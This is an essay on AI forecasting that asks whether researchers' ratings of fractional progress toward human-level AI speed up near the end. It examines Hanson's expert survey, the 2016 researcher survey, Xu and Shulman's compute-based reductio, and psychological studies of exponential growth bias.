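# Will AI progress seem to speed up as systems approach superhuman performance across the board?

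## How do researchers rate progress towards human-level AI?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) performs the tasks in question about as well as people do. To gauge progress towards it, people can score AI systems on tests or ask researchers for a progress rating, which is a person's judgement of how far or how fast a field has advanced. The rating that has mattered most for forecasts is fractional progress, the share of the distance from a stated starting point to human-level ability that a person says the field has covered.

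Between 2012 and 2017 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, asked about fifteen AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Most said 10% of the way or less, and the most common answer was 5%. At that pace human-level AI is centuries off. Yet surveys that asked AI researchers when it would arrive got answers of thirty or forty years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that the two sets of answers look incongruous and that it is unclear which deserves more trust.

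In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, predicted that ratings of progress would rise faster as AI neared across-the-board superhuman performance (doing better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task), even if the underlying improvement stayed steady. Such ratings are end-loaded, meaning they stay low for most of the effort and rise mainly in its last part. If researchers' ratings work this way, a small share covered so far is a poor guide to how much time remains.

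### What "acceleration" can mean

Suppose a machine translation researcher says in 2010 that her field has covered 10% of the distance to human-level translation. In 2013 she says 12%, and in 2016, 18%. Her estimate rose by two points and then by six, so her ratings of fractional progress accelerated. Over the same years, she might also move her forecast for human-level translation from 2060 to 2040. And she might simply feel that progress was faster after 2013 than before.

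One of these three observations can easily change without the others. She could bring her forecast date forward because she hears that a large company is about to invest heavily in translation, while her estimate of the share covered so far stays the same. Progress could feel faster to her because she remembers recent results more clearly. She could also report larger gains in the share each year and still call the pace steady, if she thinks of progress as a growth rate.

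The 2021 prediction is about the reported share. The early surveys' data on acceleration is mostly about felt pace, because they asked people whether progress had sped up and did not measure later whether the share had grown.

### Hanson's informal survey

*AI Progress Estimate* (2012) gives Hanson's own guess, made after a conference on uncertainty in AI, a branch of the field built on probability theory. He guessed that in the probability-related areas he knew best, AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years. He saw no noticeable acceleration over that period, and over thirty years he thought progress had if anything slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few colleagues at the conference with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

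He then put the question to experts he met at conferences, workshops and private events, and added their answers to the post as they came in. The table shows most of these answers. Its last column gives a linear extrapolation, which divides twenty years by the share covered to get the total time needed if the pace stays constant.

| Expert | Year | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Total years implied |
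|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 400 |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 200 |
| Wendy Hall | 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 2,000 |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 100 |
| Boi Faltings | 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | No answer | – |
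| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 2,000 |
| Timothy Meese | 2014 | Early vision processing | 5% | Slower | 400 |
| Francesca Rossi | 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 200 |
| David Kelley | 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, in the last 2–3 years only | 400 |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster, in the last five years | 200 |
| Jeff Legault | 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster, in the last five years only | 400 |
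| Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 4,000 |

A typical answer gives a total of 20 / 0.05 = 400 years, of which 20 have already passed. Hanson concluded that, at the current rate of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

Small differences in the column of shares make a large difference to the last column. Someone unsure whether to answer 5% or 10% is choosing between 400 years and 200, and it's hard to believe that anyone can judge the distance to human-level ability that finely. Disagreements between researchers in neighbouring fields are another reason to doubt the estimates. Faltings held that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable) had passed human level twenty years earlier, and Kautz agreed, while Rossi put constraint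 reasoning at 10% and slowing. Cardie gave language 20% in 2013, but Kautz gave it 10% three years later, even though he thought progress had noticeably sped up.

One expert, Peter Norvig, described progress to Hanson by what systems could do rather than as a percentage. He said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that answering deeper questions still had far to go, and that systems for retrieving facts or pages had far surpassed people at finding everything relevant. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which tabulates the answers, notes that his reply is hard to fit into the framework. His approach is still sensible, and it suggests that some experts think in terms of thresholds and give a percentage only because they are asked for one.

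Nine of the entries include an answer about the pace of progress. Four experts reported acceleration, three no change and two a slowdown. All three experts with entries from 2012 reported no change, and when AI Impacts first wrote up the survey in December 2014, Dollar was the only expert who had seen acceleration. The three who commented on pace from the middle of 2015 onwards all saw acceleration, and all placed it in the previous few years. That timing fits the spread of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. But these were different people in different fields, and with only nine answers the pattern could easily be chance.

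Hanson wanted people to judge their field as researchers had conceived of it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define the field as whatever went well. The shares therefore leave out any line of work that nobody recognised as a field twenty years earlier, however much it contributed later.

### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two leading machine-learning venues, and 352 responded. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions.

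The survey approached human-level AI in three ways, to try to average out the effects of wording. Some respondents directly gave a date for "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher bar than human-level AI in the ordinary sense. Others first forecast the automation of particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then of all jobs. The third approach was Hanson's method.

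AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of that third set of questions. Respondents named the research area they had worked in for longest and the number of years they had spent there. The survey then asked them to consider three levels of advancement:

- A, where the area was when they started working in it
- B, where it was now
- C, the point at which AI software would have "roughly human level abilities" at the area's own tasks

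They then gave the percentage of the distance from A to C that the area had covered so far, or (B − A) / (C − A). Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area, or about the same in both.

The change from Hanson's wording also changed the period being judged. His experts all judged a period of twenty years, whereas each 2016 respondent judged the time since they began working in the area, so an answer of 10% might cover two years for one person and thirty for another. The 2016 respondents also answered a confidential questionnaire, whereas most of Hanson's experts were talking to Hanson himself, whose views on the matter were known.

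Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said the first half. (A supplementary table gives slightly different figures: 65% for the second half, 11% for the first and 24% for no difference.) Hanson's early answers had suggested that AI was advancing at an even rate, but this larger sample, taken four years later, did not support that.

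It is less clear what this result implies about the long run, because the median career length among respondents was six years. The typical respondent was therefore comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016, so the 67% mostly reflects the first years of the deep-learning boom. There may also be a selection effect, since people whose area had stalled were less likely to have a paper at one of the two conferences in 2015, and so less likely to receive the survey. The question also left respondents to interpret "rate of progress" themselves, which turns out to matter.

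### From shares to dates

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) later turned both sets of answers into dates. For each 2016 respondent, it divides the years they had worked in their area by the share of the way covered, which gives a total number of years. It then subtracts the years already worked, and four more to count from 2020. Someone with ten years in an area that had come 20% of the way gets a total of 10 / 0.2 = 50 years, which leaves 50 - 10 - 4 = 36 years from 2020.

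| Group | Responses | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, all respondents | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 |

A 5% answer given in 2012 implies a total of 400 years. Subtracting the 20 years that had passed by then and the 8 between 2012 and 2020 gives Hanson's figure of 372.

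The overall figure of 36 years seems to resolve the puzzle, but its match with the 2016 survey is probably largely a coincidence. The median respondent to the direct question in 2016 put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence forty years out, which is 36 years from 2020. But that answer is for when machines beat people at everything, while the overall figure is for when a typical research area reaches rough parity with people. The direct answers also varied a lot with the wording. AI Impacts reports that the median went from forty years to ninety among people who had first considered particular occupations, although machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. An extrapolation of 86 years would have matched the survey just as well, since ninety years from 2016 is 86 years from 2020.

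The extrapolation also depends on two assumptions, both stated by AI Impacts. The first is that progress will continue at the average rate each person has seen so far. If the acceleration that most respondents reported continues, the estimated dates are too late. The second, shakier assumption is that human-level AI will arrive when the median research area reaches human level. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) points out that some areas are named for methods, like reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and others for results, like speech recognition. A few very successful methods might automate every task while most other methods remain far from human level. It also isn't obvious what human-level ability would mean for "graphical models", another area that respondents named.

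The breakdown by breadth is also odd. Answers from people who named machine learning as a whole imply 32 years to human level, compared with 44 for people who named a narrow area. If machine learning as a whole reaches human level, its parts presumably have too, so the estimate for narrow areas should be the shorter one.

In 2016, veterans gave much longer estimates than newcomers. Hanson had suggested in an email exchange with AI Impacts that experience might explain why the estimates he collected were so much longer, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Limiting the 2016 answers to people with that much experience raises the median from 36 years to 142, which is closer to Hanson's 372 but is based on only eight people.

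Veteran researchers don't seem to be more pessimistic in general. Grace and colleagues found that seniority, measured as years since the start of a PhD, did not predict direct forecasts of high-level machine intelligence. The difference between veterans and newer researchers appears when they rate how far their area has come and someone else uses division to turn those ratings into forecasts.

AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have come recently, so that a veteran's average includes many slow years, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Rough arithmetic supports the second explanation, at least in part. A person with exactly twenty years in an area gets 142 by answering 12%, and a person with five years gets 24 by answering 15%. If their area had moved at a steady pace and the newcomer's 15% were right, the veteran should have said about 41%. Even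 if all the progress in those twenty years had come in the last five, the veteran should have said 15%, the same as the newcomer.

The two answers are consistent only if nearly all progress is recent, or if people give a modest figure, say 10 or 15%, whatever the period. These careers are illustrative. The actual respondents worked in different areas for different lengths of time, and eight veterans are too few to settle the question. But if people do give a similar modest percentage regardless of the period, the extrapolated dates mostly reflect how long the respondents have been in their fields.

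### Why shares and dates might clash

Grace wrote her list of possible explanations in January 2015, before the larger survey existed, and the 2016 results bear on several of them.

Some explanations concern who answered. Hanson's small sample may have overrepresented slow fields or people who are hard to impress, and his conversational method may have encouraged people to agree with him. The drop from 372 years to 36 in the larger and more anonymous 2016 survey suggests that the sample did matter, but the two surveys also covered different fields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which no one named in 2016. Different kinds of people may also be willing to answer the two kinds of question, though this explanation looks weaker for the 2016 survey, which assigned questions at random.

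The explanation in Grace's title draws on research into how people plan. Someone who takes the inside view of a project estimates its length from the steps that remain and how long each should take. Someone who takes the outside view looks instead at how long similar efforts took. People who estimate their own projects from the inside tend to badly underestimate the time they need, and the outside view helps to correct this. Researchers are likely to take the inside view when asked directly for the date of human-level AI, whereas asking them about the last twenty years and then dividing to get a date is closer to the outside view. On this account, the estimates of centuries are more accurate than the estimates of decades, which reflect people's usual optimism about their own work.

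Hanson relies on this argument, and it is a serious one. Its weakness is that estimating fractional progress is only partly an outside view. A builder who extrapolates from the last ten houses has recorded completion dates, but a researcher who says "5%" has no comparable record and has to imagine what human-level ability in the field would require and how far away it is. The outside view is supposed to avoid that sort of judgement. The method then divides by the researcher's estimate, so an error in it carries through to the predicted date. Grace noted some disagreement over which method is more reliable, and suggested comparing the two on predictions that people could check sooner.

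She also allowed that one of the two questions may be so difficult that its answers are meaningless. The 2016 survey gave some support to that suspicion about the direct forecasts, whose dates shifted too easily to be a good standard for judging the shares. Besides the jump from forty years to ninety, people who gave a date for a 50% chance said forty years, while people who gave the chance within forty years said 30%. In aggregate, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who took theirs in North America expected it in 74.

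Two more of her explanations would allow both sets of answers to be correct. Researchers may expect a few fast-moving areas to produce AI with the full range of human skills, in which case slow progress in the typical area would hardly matter. Or they may expect progress to accelerate for reasons that their descriptions of past progress do not reflect.

The explanation that matters most for the 2021 prediction is Grace's suggestion that people may use different scales to judge how far the field has come and whether it is accelerating. They judge how far it has come by comparing its present position with what remains, but they may judge acceleration by growth rates, in which case steady exponential growth would not count as acceleration.

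An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that ability in some field can be measured on a scale, that it was 1 unit twenty years ago, and that it doubles every ten years. It is now 4 units, a gain of 3. If a researcher says this gain is 5% of the way to human level, the whole distance is 60 units and human level is at 61. Under linear extrapolation, at 3 units every twenty years, the remaining 57 units would take 380 years. But if ability keeps doubling every ten years, it will reach 64 units in forty years, passing human level just before then.

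This researcher can say, without contradiction, that the field has come 5% of the way in twenty years, that progress has not noticeably accelerated, and that human-level ability is about forty years off. AI researchers in the early 2010s were saying roughly the same three things. In the example, most of the reported progress would also come late. After another twenty years the field would have come 25% of the way, and the remaining 75% would take just under twenty years more.

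The example shows that the answers can be consistent, but not that ability in any field grows exponentially towards a human level, or that the researchers had such growth in mind. Neither Hanson's questions nor those in the 2016 survey covered what scale people were using. The second-half question doesn't help much, because if progress had doubled steadily, a person who thinks in growth rates would answer "about the same" and a person who thinks in absolute gains would answer "the second half". Some of the 67% who reported faster progress and some of the 24% who reported no difference may therefore have been describing the same pattern of progress.

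### What one round of questions leaves open

Hanson recorded one rating per expert for each field, and each respondent answered the 2016 survey once. Neither source can show whether a person's rating grew more in later years than in earlier ones, which is what the 2021 prediction is about. Comparing newcomers with veterans is a poor substitute, since they differ in starting point, research area and perhaps temperament. The second-half question is about change, but it relies on memory, and what has happened since probably affects how impressed people remember being ten years ago.

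It is feasible to survey the same researchers again. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted respondents to the 2016 survey in 2019 and could match the answers of 49 of them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the fractional-progress and second-half questions word for word, and gave returning participants the same questions they had received the first time.

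A less obvious problem is how AI Impacts cleaned the 2016 data. It left out the four of 111 responses that said an area had already come 100% or more of the way to human level. This is reasonable for estimating the time remaining, since an area that has reached human level has none left, and four responses could not have moved the median much.

The same rule would make ratings misleading if they were tracked over time, because it excludes areas that have passed human level. Suppose there are ten research areas, five rated at 20% and five at 80%, so the median is 50%. Ten years later, the slow five have reached 30% and the fast five have passed human level. The median rating falls from 50% to 30%, even though every area has advanced.

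## Why might ratings of progress rise fastest near the end?

Xu and Shulman's argument starts with a saver who deposits $1 at 10% interest a year and wants $10 billion. The first $1 billion takes about 217 years, and the other $9 billion takes only 24 more. When the balance reaches $1 billion, the saver could reasonably claim to be 10% of the way there. A linear extrapolation from that claim gives a total of 2,174 years, about nine times the actual figure.

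The saver could instead count how many times the money has grown tenfold. Turning $1 into $10 billion takes ten tenfold increases, so by this measure the saver is 10% of the way there after 24 years, with $10 in the bank. Multiplying 24 years by ten gives 240 years, which is roughly the right total. This measure is a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. Linear extrapolation works on it because the money grows exponentially, by the same factor every year.

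Both percentages are fair measures of how far the saver has come, but only the logarithmic one gives a sensible finish date when someone divides the elapsed time by it.

The distinction matters because some inputs to AI research have grown like the savings. One is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The compute available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson began asking his question. An expert who estimates that the field covered 5% of the distance in those years is estimating the progress made while compute grew a thousandfold. If we extend that pace for centuries because we expect past conditions to continue, we are assuming that compute will keep growing at the same rate all that time.

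### Where 372 more years of growth would lead

To work out how much compute that would be, Xu and Shulman assumed that spending on the largest training run keeps pace with the world economy, which would grow more than 10^5 times in 372 years at 3.5% a year. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and at that rate it would fall by a factor of about 10^48 over the same period. Together these multiply the compute available for one training run by about 10^53. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, so the largest run in the 2390s would use about 10^76 FLOP.

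This is far more computation than evolution needed to produce human intelligence, and more than physics seems to allow. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and by a rough calculation, all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would supply enough energy for about 10^55 erasures at room temperature. Xu and Shulman knew that their trend exceeded physical limits. They meant the absurd result to show that something in the premises is wrong.

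If evolution produced human minds through blind variation and selection with much less computation than 10^76 FLOP, engineers who know what they are aiming for shouldn't need that much. People could only ever find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, so its success here could have been a fluke that hides how hard the problem is. Xu and Shulman doubt that this effect hides much difficulty, based on the timing of evolutionary steps, convergent evolution (similar traits arising independently in separate lineages) and what existing hardware and software can already do.

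The same method gives much less dramatic results for the shorter estimates from the 2016 survey. The last row of this table applies Xu and Shulman's assumptions to a figure for which they published no total.

| Basis of the estimate | Years from 2020 | Growth in compute | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 | 10^53 | 10^76 FLOP |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more in the area | 142 | 10^20 | 10^43 FLOP |
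| 2016 survey, all respondents | 36 | 10^5 | 10^28 FLOP |

Xu and Shulman call the 142-year result "more arguable but still extremely high". It would mean that AI developers need about as much compute as evolution did, despite the advantages of intentional design, and that AI improves with scale much more slowly than deep learning had up to that point.

The 36-year result isn't absurd. They object to estimates of this length because the recent progress behind them came from a surge in spending that could not last. Compute for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Thirty more years of that growth would multiply compute by 10^30, and cheaper hardware would account for a factor of only about 10^4. Spending would have to grow by the remaining factor of 10^26, so even a budget that started at one dollar would end up about a trillion times larger than the output of the world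 economy.

The growth in compute that produced the recent gains has to slow, which is a reason to expect slower progress. Xu and Shulman still expected ratings of progress to accelerate as AI neared superhuman performance across the board, so they must have thought that each further increase in compute would raise the ratings much more than the last.

### When steady growth makes ratings accelerate

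Let x be the logarithm of compute, so that x rises by one with every tenfold increase, and let v be the speed at which x rises. Suppose that the rated share of progress depends only on compute, as some function f(x). Then:

- Pace of the rating = f′(x) × v
- Change in that pace = f″(x) × v² + f′(x) × v′

Here f′ is the number of percentage points the rating gains from a tenfold increase in compute, f″ shows whether that number is growing, and v′ shows whether compute growth is speeding up. When compute grows at a steady exponential rate, v′ is zero, so whether the rating accelerates depends only on f″. If the rating is linear in the logarithm of compute, f″ is zero and the rating climbs at a constant pace. If the rating is convex, meaning its graph against x bends upward, f″ is positive and the rating accelerates.

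In a typical answer to Hanson's survey, a thousandfold increase in compute corresponds to 5 percentage points of progress toward human-level AI, or about 1.7 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 0 to 100% would take 60 tenfold increases. Suppose that 10^43 FLOP would be enough for human-level AI, and that the field was still only 5 or 10% of the way there when GPT-3 appeared. The remaining 90 or 95 points would have to come from 20 tenfold increases, at more than 4 points each. If 10^30 FLOP were enough, each tenfold increase would have to add about 13 points. Anyone who accepts the low ratings but thinks that human-level AI needs less than an astronomical amount of compute must therefore expect ratings to rise at least somewhat faster per tenfold increase later on.

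The time a rating takes to reach 100% depends heavily on the shape of its growth curve. Suppose researchers rate their field at 1% in one year and at 5% twenty years later. A linear curve and an exponential curve both fit these two ratings exactly. If the rating grows linearly, by 4 points every twenty years, it reaches 100% about 495 years after the first rating. If it grows exponentially, by a factor of five every twenty years, it reaches 100% about 57 years after the first rating, only 37 years after it stood at 5%.

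However, the averages don't show where the extra points fall. A rating that tripled its pace soon after 2012 and then climbed steadily would fit them as well as one that stayed low until the last few tenfold increases. Only the second has most of its gains near the end, as the 2021 prediction requires.

Changes in the growth of compute also affect ratings. If developers suddenly spend more, v′ is positive and ratings can accelerate without any convexity. Xu and Shulman count the reports of faster progress in the 2016 survey as evidence for end-loading, but those reports came from years when spending on the largest models was surging, so either cause could explain them. A slowdown in compute growth has the opposite effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of AI capability with OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. In the paper's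 main illustration, slower compute growth pushes the arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. Trends have changed since then and those dates may be well off, but the four-year delay suggests how strong the effect could be.

### The chimpanzee comparison

Xu and Shulman use human evolution to argue that ratings of progress would rise most near the end. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size. Yet people would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level. The human brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, but that last growth came with language, mathematics and science.

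The figure for brain size holds only on a logarithmic scale. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about a third as much as a human's, so on a linear scale a low rating for chimpanzee-level AI would be unsurprising. Using a logarithmic scale is consistent with Xu and Shulman's claim that ratings curve upward when plotted against the logarithm of the inputs.

I find it harder to say how much of the gap comes from brains at all.

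Humans also learn from thousands of years of accumulated culture, and a person raised without it would seem much less impressive. Evolution didn't select directly for mathematics or science, so its record may be a poor guide to how abilities develop when engineers pursue them directly. The comparison with evolution is better evidence that people give most credit to the abilities that set humans apart, which came last.

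### Other explanations for the low ratings

The reductio shows that low ratings and linear extrapolation can't both be right. Xu and Shulman keep the ratings and replace the straight line with an accelerating curve, but the ratings could be wrong instead. They describe answers to such surveys as "generally not very considered", which makes those answers a weak basis for predicting later ones. Newcomers and veterans gave similar answers in 2016, which suggests that researchers name a modest percentage whatever period they have in mind. If so, the absurd extrapolation discredits only the percentages. Ratings might then not accelerate at all, because a researcher asked again ten years later could give another modest percentage.

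Progress may also be limited by ideas rather than compute. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the argument "a pretty clear reductio", but noted that someone could reject it by claiming that even infinite compute would not help people who don't know how to build human-level AI. Shah mostly disagreed with this objection, thinking that enough compute would probably be sufficient. In Shah's view, the proportion of the problem solved grows more like an exponential because the inputs grow exponentially, so the last 90% can take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

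People have long worried that hardware won't be enough without the right ideas. A review of forecasting methods by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the writer Vernor Vinge based a 1993 prediction on hardware trends and acknowledged ten years later that sufficient hardware might arrive before the software. It also quotes Hanson's reminder that "AI takes software, not just hardware." If some essential idea is missing, researchers could have far more compute than evolution used and still fail to make progress. With 10^76 FLOP, though, they could try something close to rerunning evolution, which needs fewer ideas about how minds work, although they would still have to know what environment to simulate.

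Better software can also substitute for compute by getting the same result with fewer operations. Two researchers whose estimates appear in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* both attribute about half of recent AI progress to software. If that half works like extra compute, the inputs have grown even faster than hardware has, and extending the trend for 372 years becomes more absurd. So the importance of ideas weakens the reductio only if ideas are a separate requirement that compute can't replace.

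Hanson can't easily avoid the problem this way. He has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore on limited hardware, so algorithms improve as hardware does. He has also measured the distance to human-level AI in doublings of the world economy. At one doubling every fifteen years, three centuries contain twenty doublings, and Hanson argued that an economy doubling every month could complete ten of them in ten months. Xu and Shulman take this as a sign that he really means growth in inputs and accepts the enormous requirements that follow.

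### Hanson on hardware and automation

Hanson also argues for steady progress from the history of automation. In a 2011 discussion with Martin Ford, who writes about automation and jobs, he said that machines had taken over human work slowly and methodically for many decades, and that no sudden threshold was near. Econlib (2011) replied that the bottom of a long S-curve can look like a straight line for quite a while. Hanson commented on that reply that he did expect a speedup and "a big sudden effect" within a century, but not soon. He and his critics therefore disagreed more about when progress would accelerate than about whether it would.

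*Lognormal Jobs*, a post by Hanson, explains how exponential gains in hardware could have only linear effects. Hanson supposes that a computer needs a certain amount of computing power to do each kind of job, and that these amounts follow a lognormal distribution, which forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Computing power that grows exponentially moves along this curve at a constant speed. If the curve is wide, computers take over jobs at a roughly steady rate, which Hanson thinks is about what has happened.

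Hanson draws the same inference from history in a Reason review of a book by Ford. Computer prices fell sharply for seventy years while jobs were displaced at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that jobs differ greatly in the computing power they need. Hanson allows that jobs may clump at some levels, causing bursts and lulls. A reader suggested that clumping is likely at the difficult end if harder jobs also tend to be more valuable. One reply to such objections was that the requirements of real jobs vary widely, and that there is no clear reason for many jobs to sit right at the limit of human ability.

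Under the bell curve, the rate of automation rises until half of the jobs are automated, then falls. At the halfway point it is nearly four times as high as when 5% are automated. In the invented case above, if the share follows this curve and rises from 1% to 5% in twenty years, it reaches 50% about 68 years after the start and 99% after about 137. Hanson's model therefore predicts a considerable acceleration from a low starting point. It differs from the 2021 prediction mainly in the second half, when progress under Hanson's model slows because only the most demanding jobs remain.

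Automation and ratings of progress can also move at different rates. A company may take years to replace workers with a system that researchers already consider as good as a person, and researchers may be impressed by abilities that no employer wants. The steady history of automation therefore supports a steady rating only to the extent that people judge progress by the work machines have taken over. Hanson's long timelines also rest on his broader view, reported in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that progress is unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

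### Exponential growth bias

People misjudge exponential growth in many areas besides AI. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, which *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* defines, following earlier work, as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively."

In classic experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first few values of a growing series and asked them to predict a later one by intuition. Ninety percent of the subjects gave less than half the correct value. In a typical series, an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and reaches 22,026 five years later.

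Wagenaar and Sagaria found that people seem to correctly multiply by a constant each year, but use a constant that is much too small. They account for only about 20% of the exponent when they see numbers, and about 4% when they see a graph. For the series above, 20% of the exponent means multiplying by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, which gives a prediction of about 400.

In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar tested whether people predict exponential growth better when it is presented as a decline. Population growth, for example, can be presented as the shrinking area of land per person. Thirty-five students in Utrecht saw falling series and had thirty seconds for each. The best quarter made correct predictions, and the median student took account of 54 to 65% of the exponent. In a second experiment, 27 students compared rising and falling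 curves that would reach the edge of a graph at the same moment. In 67% of the comparisons, they expected the falling curve to reach it first.

More data doesn't help people extrapolate exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of growth. Students who saw seven points made predictions about a third as high as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this, because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink when more values are shown in between. If the same holds for AI, a researcher who follows every new paper might underestimate the trend more than someone who checks on the field every five years. This is only a guess, because nobody in these experiments was judging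 a research field.

The coronavirus pandemic prompted new studies. *Intuition and exponential growth* used a scenario in which an infectious disease starts with 974 cases and grows for thirty days.

| How subjects learned the growth | True number of cases | Median estimate | Share who underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
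| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

The figures in *Intuition and exponential growth* show that faster growth makes the bias more common and that thinking in doubling times makes it less common. The faster disease grows about a thousandfold, as compute did over the twenty years that Hanson's experts were judging. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* uses the same scenario and also describes the benefit of slowing the disease as time gained, with about 50 more days before the country reached a million cases. Expressing growth as time puts it on a scale close to the saver's logarithmic one.

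People who rate progress are judging the past, whereas most of these experiments have people predict the future. An exception is *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), in which Americans in March 2020 estimated the number of coronavirus cases in the country on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they understated the growth by 45.7%. If researchers remember their field's past in the same way, they will attribute too much progress to the early years and too little to the recent ones, and an acceleration will look to them like steady progress.

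Ratings can rise fastest near the end even without the bias. The saver who claims to be 10% of the way there at $1 billion is right, and goes wrong only by dividing the 217 years taken so far by 10% to estimate the total time. The researchers in the early surveys don't seem to have extrapolated this way, since their direct forecasts were in decades, not centuries. But the bias can explain why linear extrapolation seems so natural, and why people who rely on it may find the last stretch surprisingly fast.

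### Are experts immune?

Mathematical training offers less protection against misreading graphs than one might hope. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) compared 47 students of foreign languages with 48 students of computer science. Each student saw invented coronavirus figures for three countries on a graph with either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The two groups did about equally well, but the scale mattered a great deal. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% answered correctly from the logarithmic graph and 60% from the linear one. When asked to read off a value, 42% answered correctly from the logarithmic graph and 86% from the linear one. A short lesson then helped both groups, especially the computer science students.

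Other evidence on training is mixed. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite one study in which people with more mathematical knowledge underestimated growth less, and another in which neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes made a difference. Lammers and colleagues note that the bias persists even when people are paid for correct answers, but they also found that splitting the estimate into steps reduces it. People who estimated future cases in three-day steps, matching the time cases took to double, gave final figures 173% higher than people who made a single guess.

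None of these experiments tested AI researchers, who can plot a trend on a logarithmic scale. The subjects mostly had to answer quickly and by intuition, much as an expert does when naming a percentage at a conference, but not when building a forecast.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. It extends a trend of AI capabilities doubling every seven months to project systems about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, but cautions that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. The 5,000-fold figure also depends on the scale used to measure capability. A rating of fractional progress can't go above 100%, so it can't rise 5,000-fold from 5%, or even from 1%, and the trend alone doesn't show how people's ratings will move.

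Forecasting contests come closest to testing experts for exponential growth bias. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult tests, MATH and MMLU. Scores rose significantly faster than the forecasters expected, and AI experts had underpredicted progress even more. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023. These results fit the bias, but a score with a maximum of 100% can't grow exponentially for long, and the experts may have failed to foresee new methods or larger budgets.

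## Is the human range narrow enough for AI to seem to leap across it?

Xu and Shulman's comparison with chimpanzees suggests that ratings climb steeply as AI goes from an ape's abilities to a person's. According to an older argument, the steepest climb comes a little later, within the human range (the span of ability from a beginner to the best human performer).

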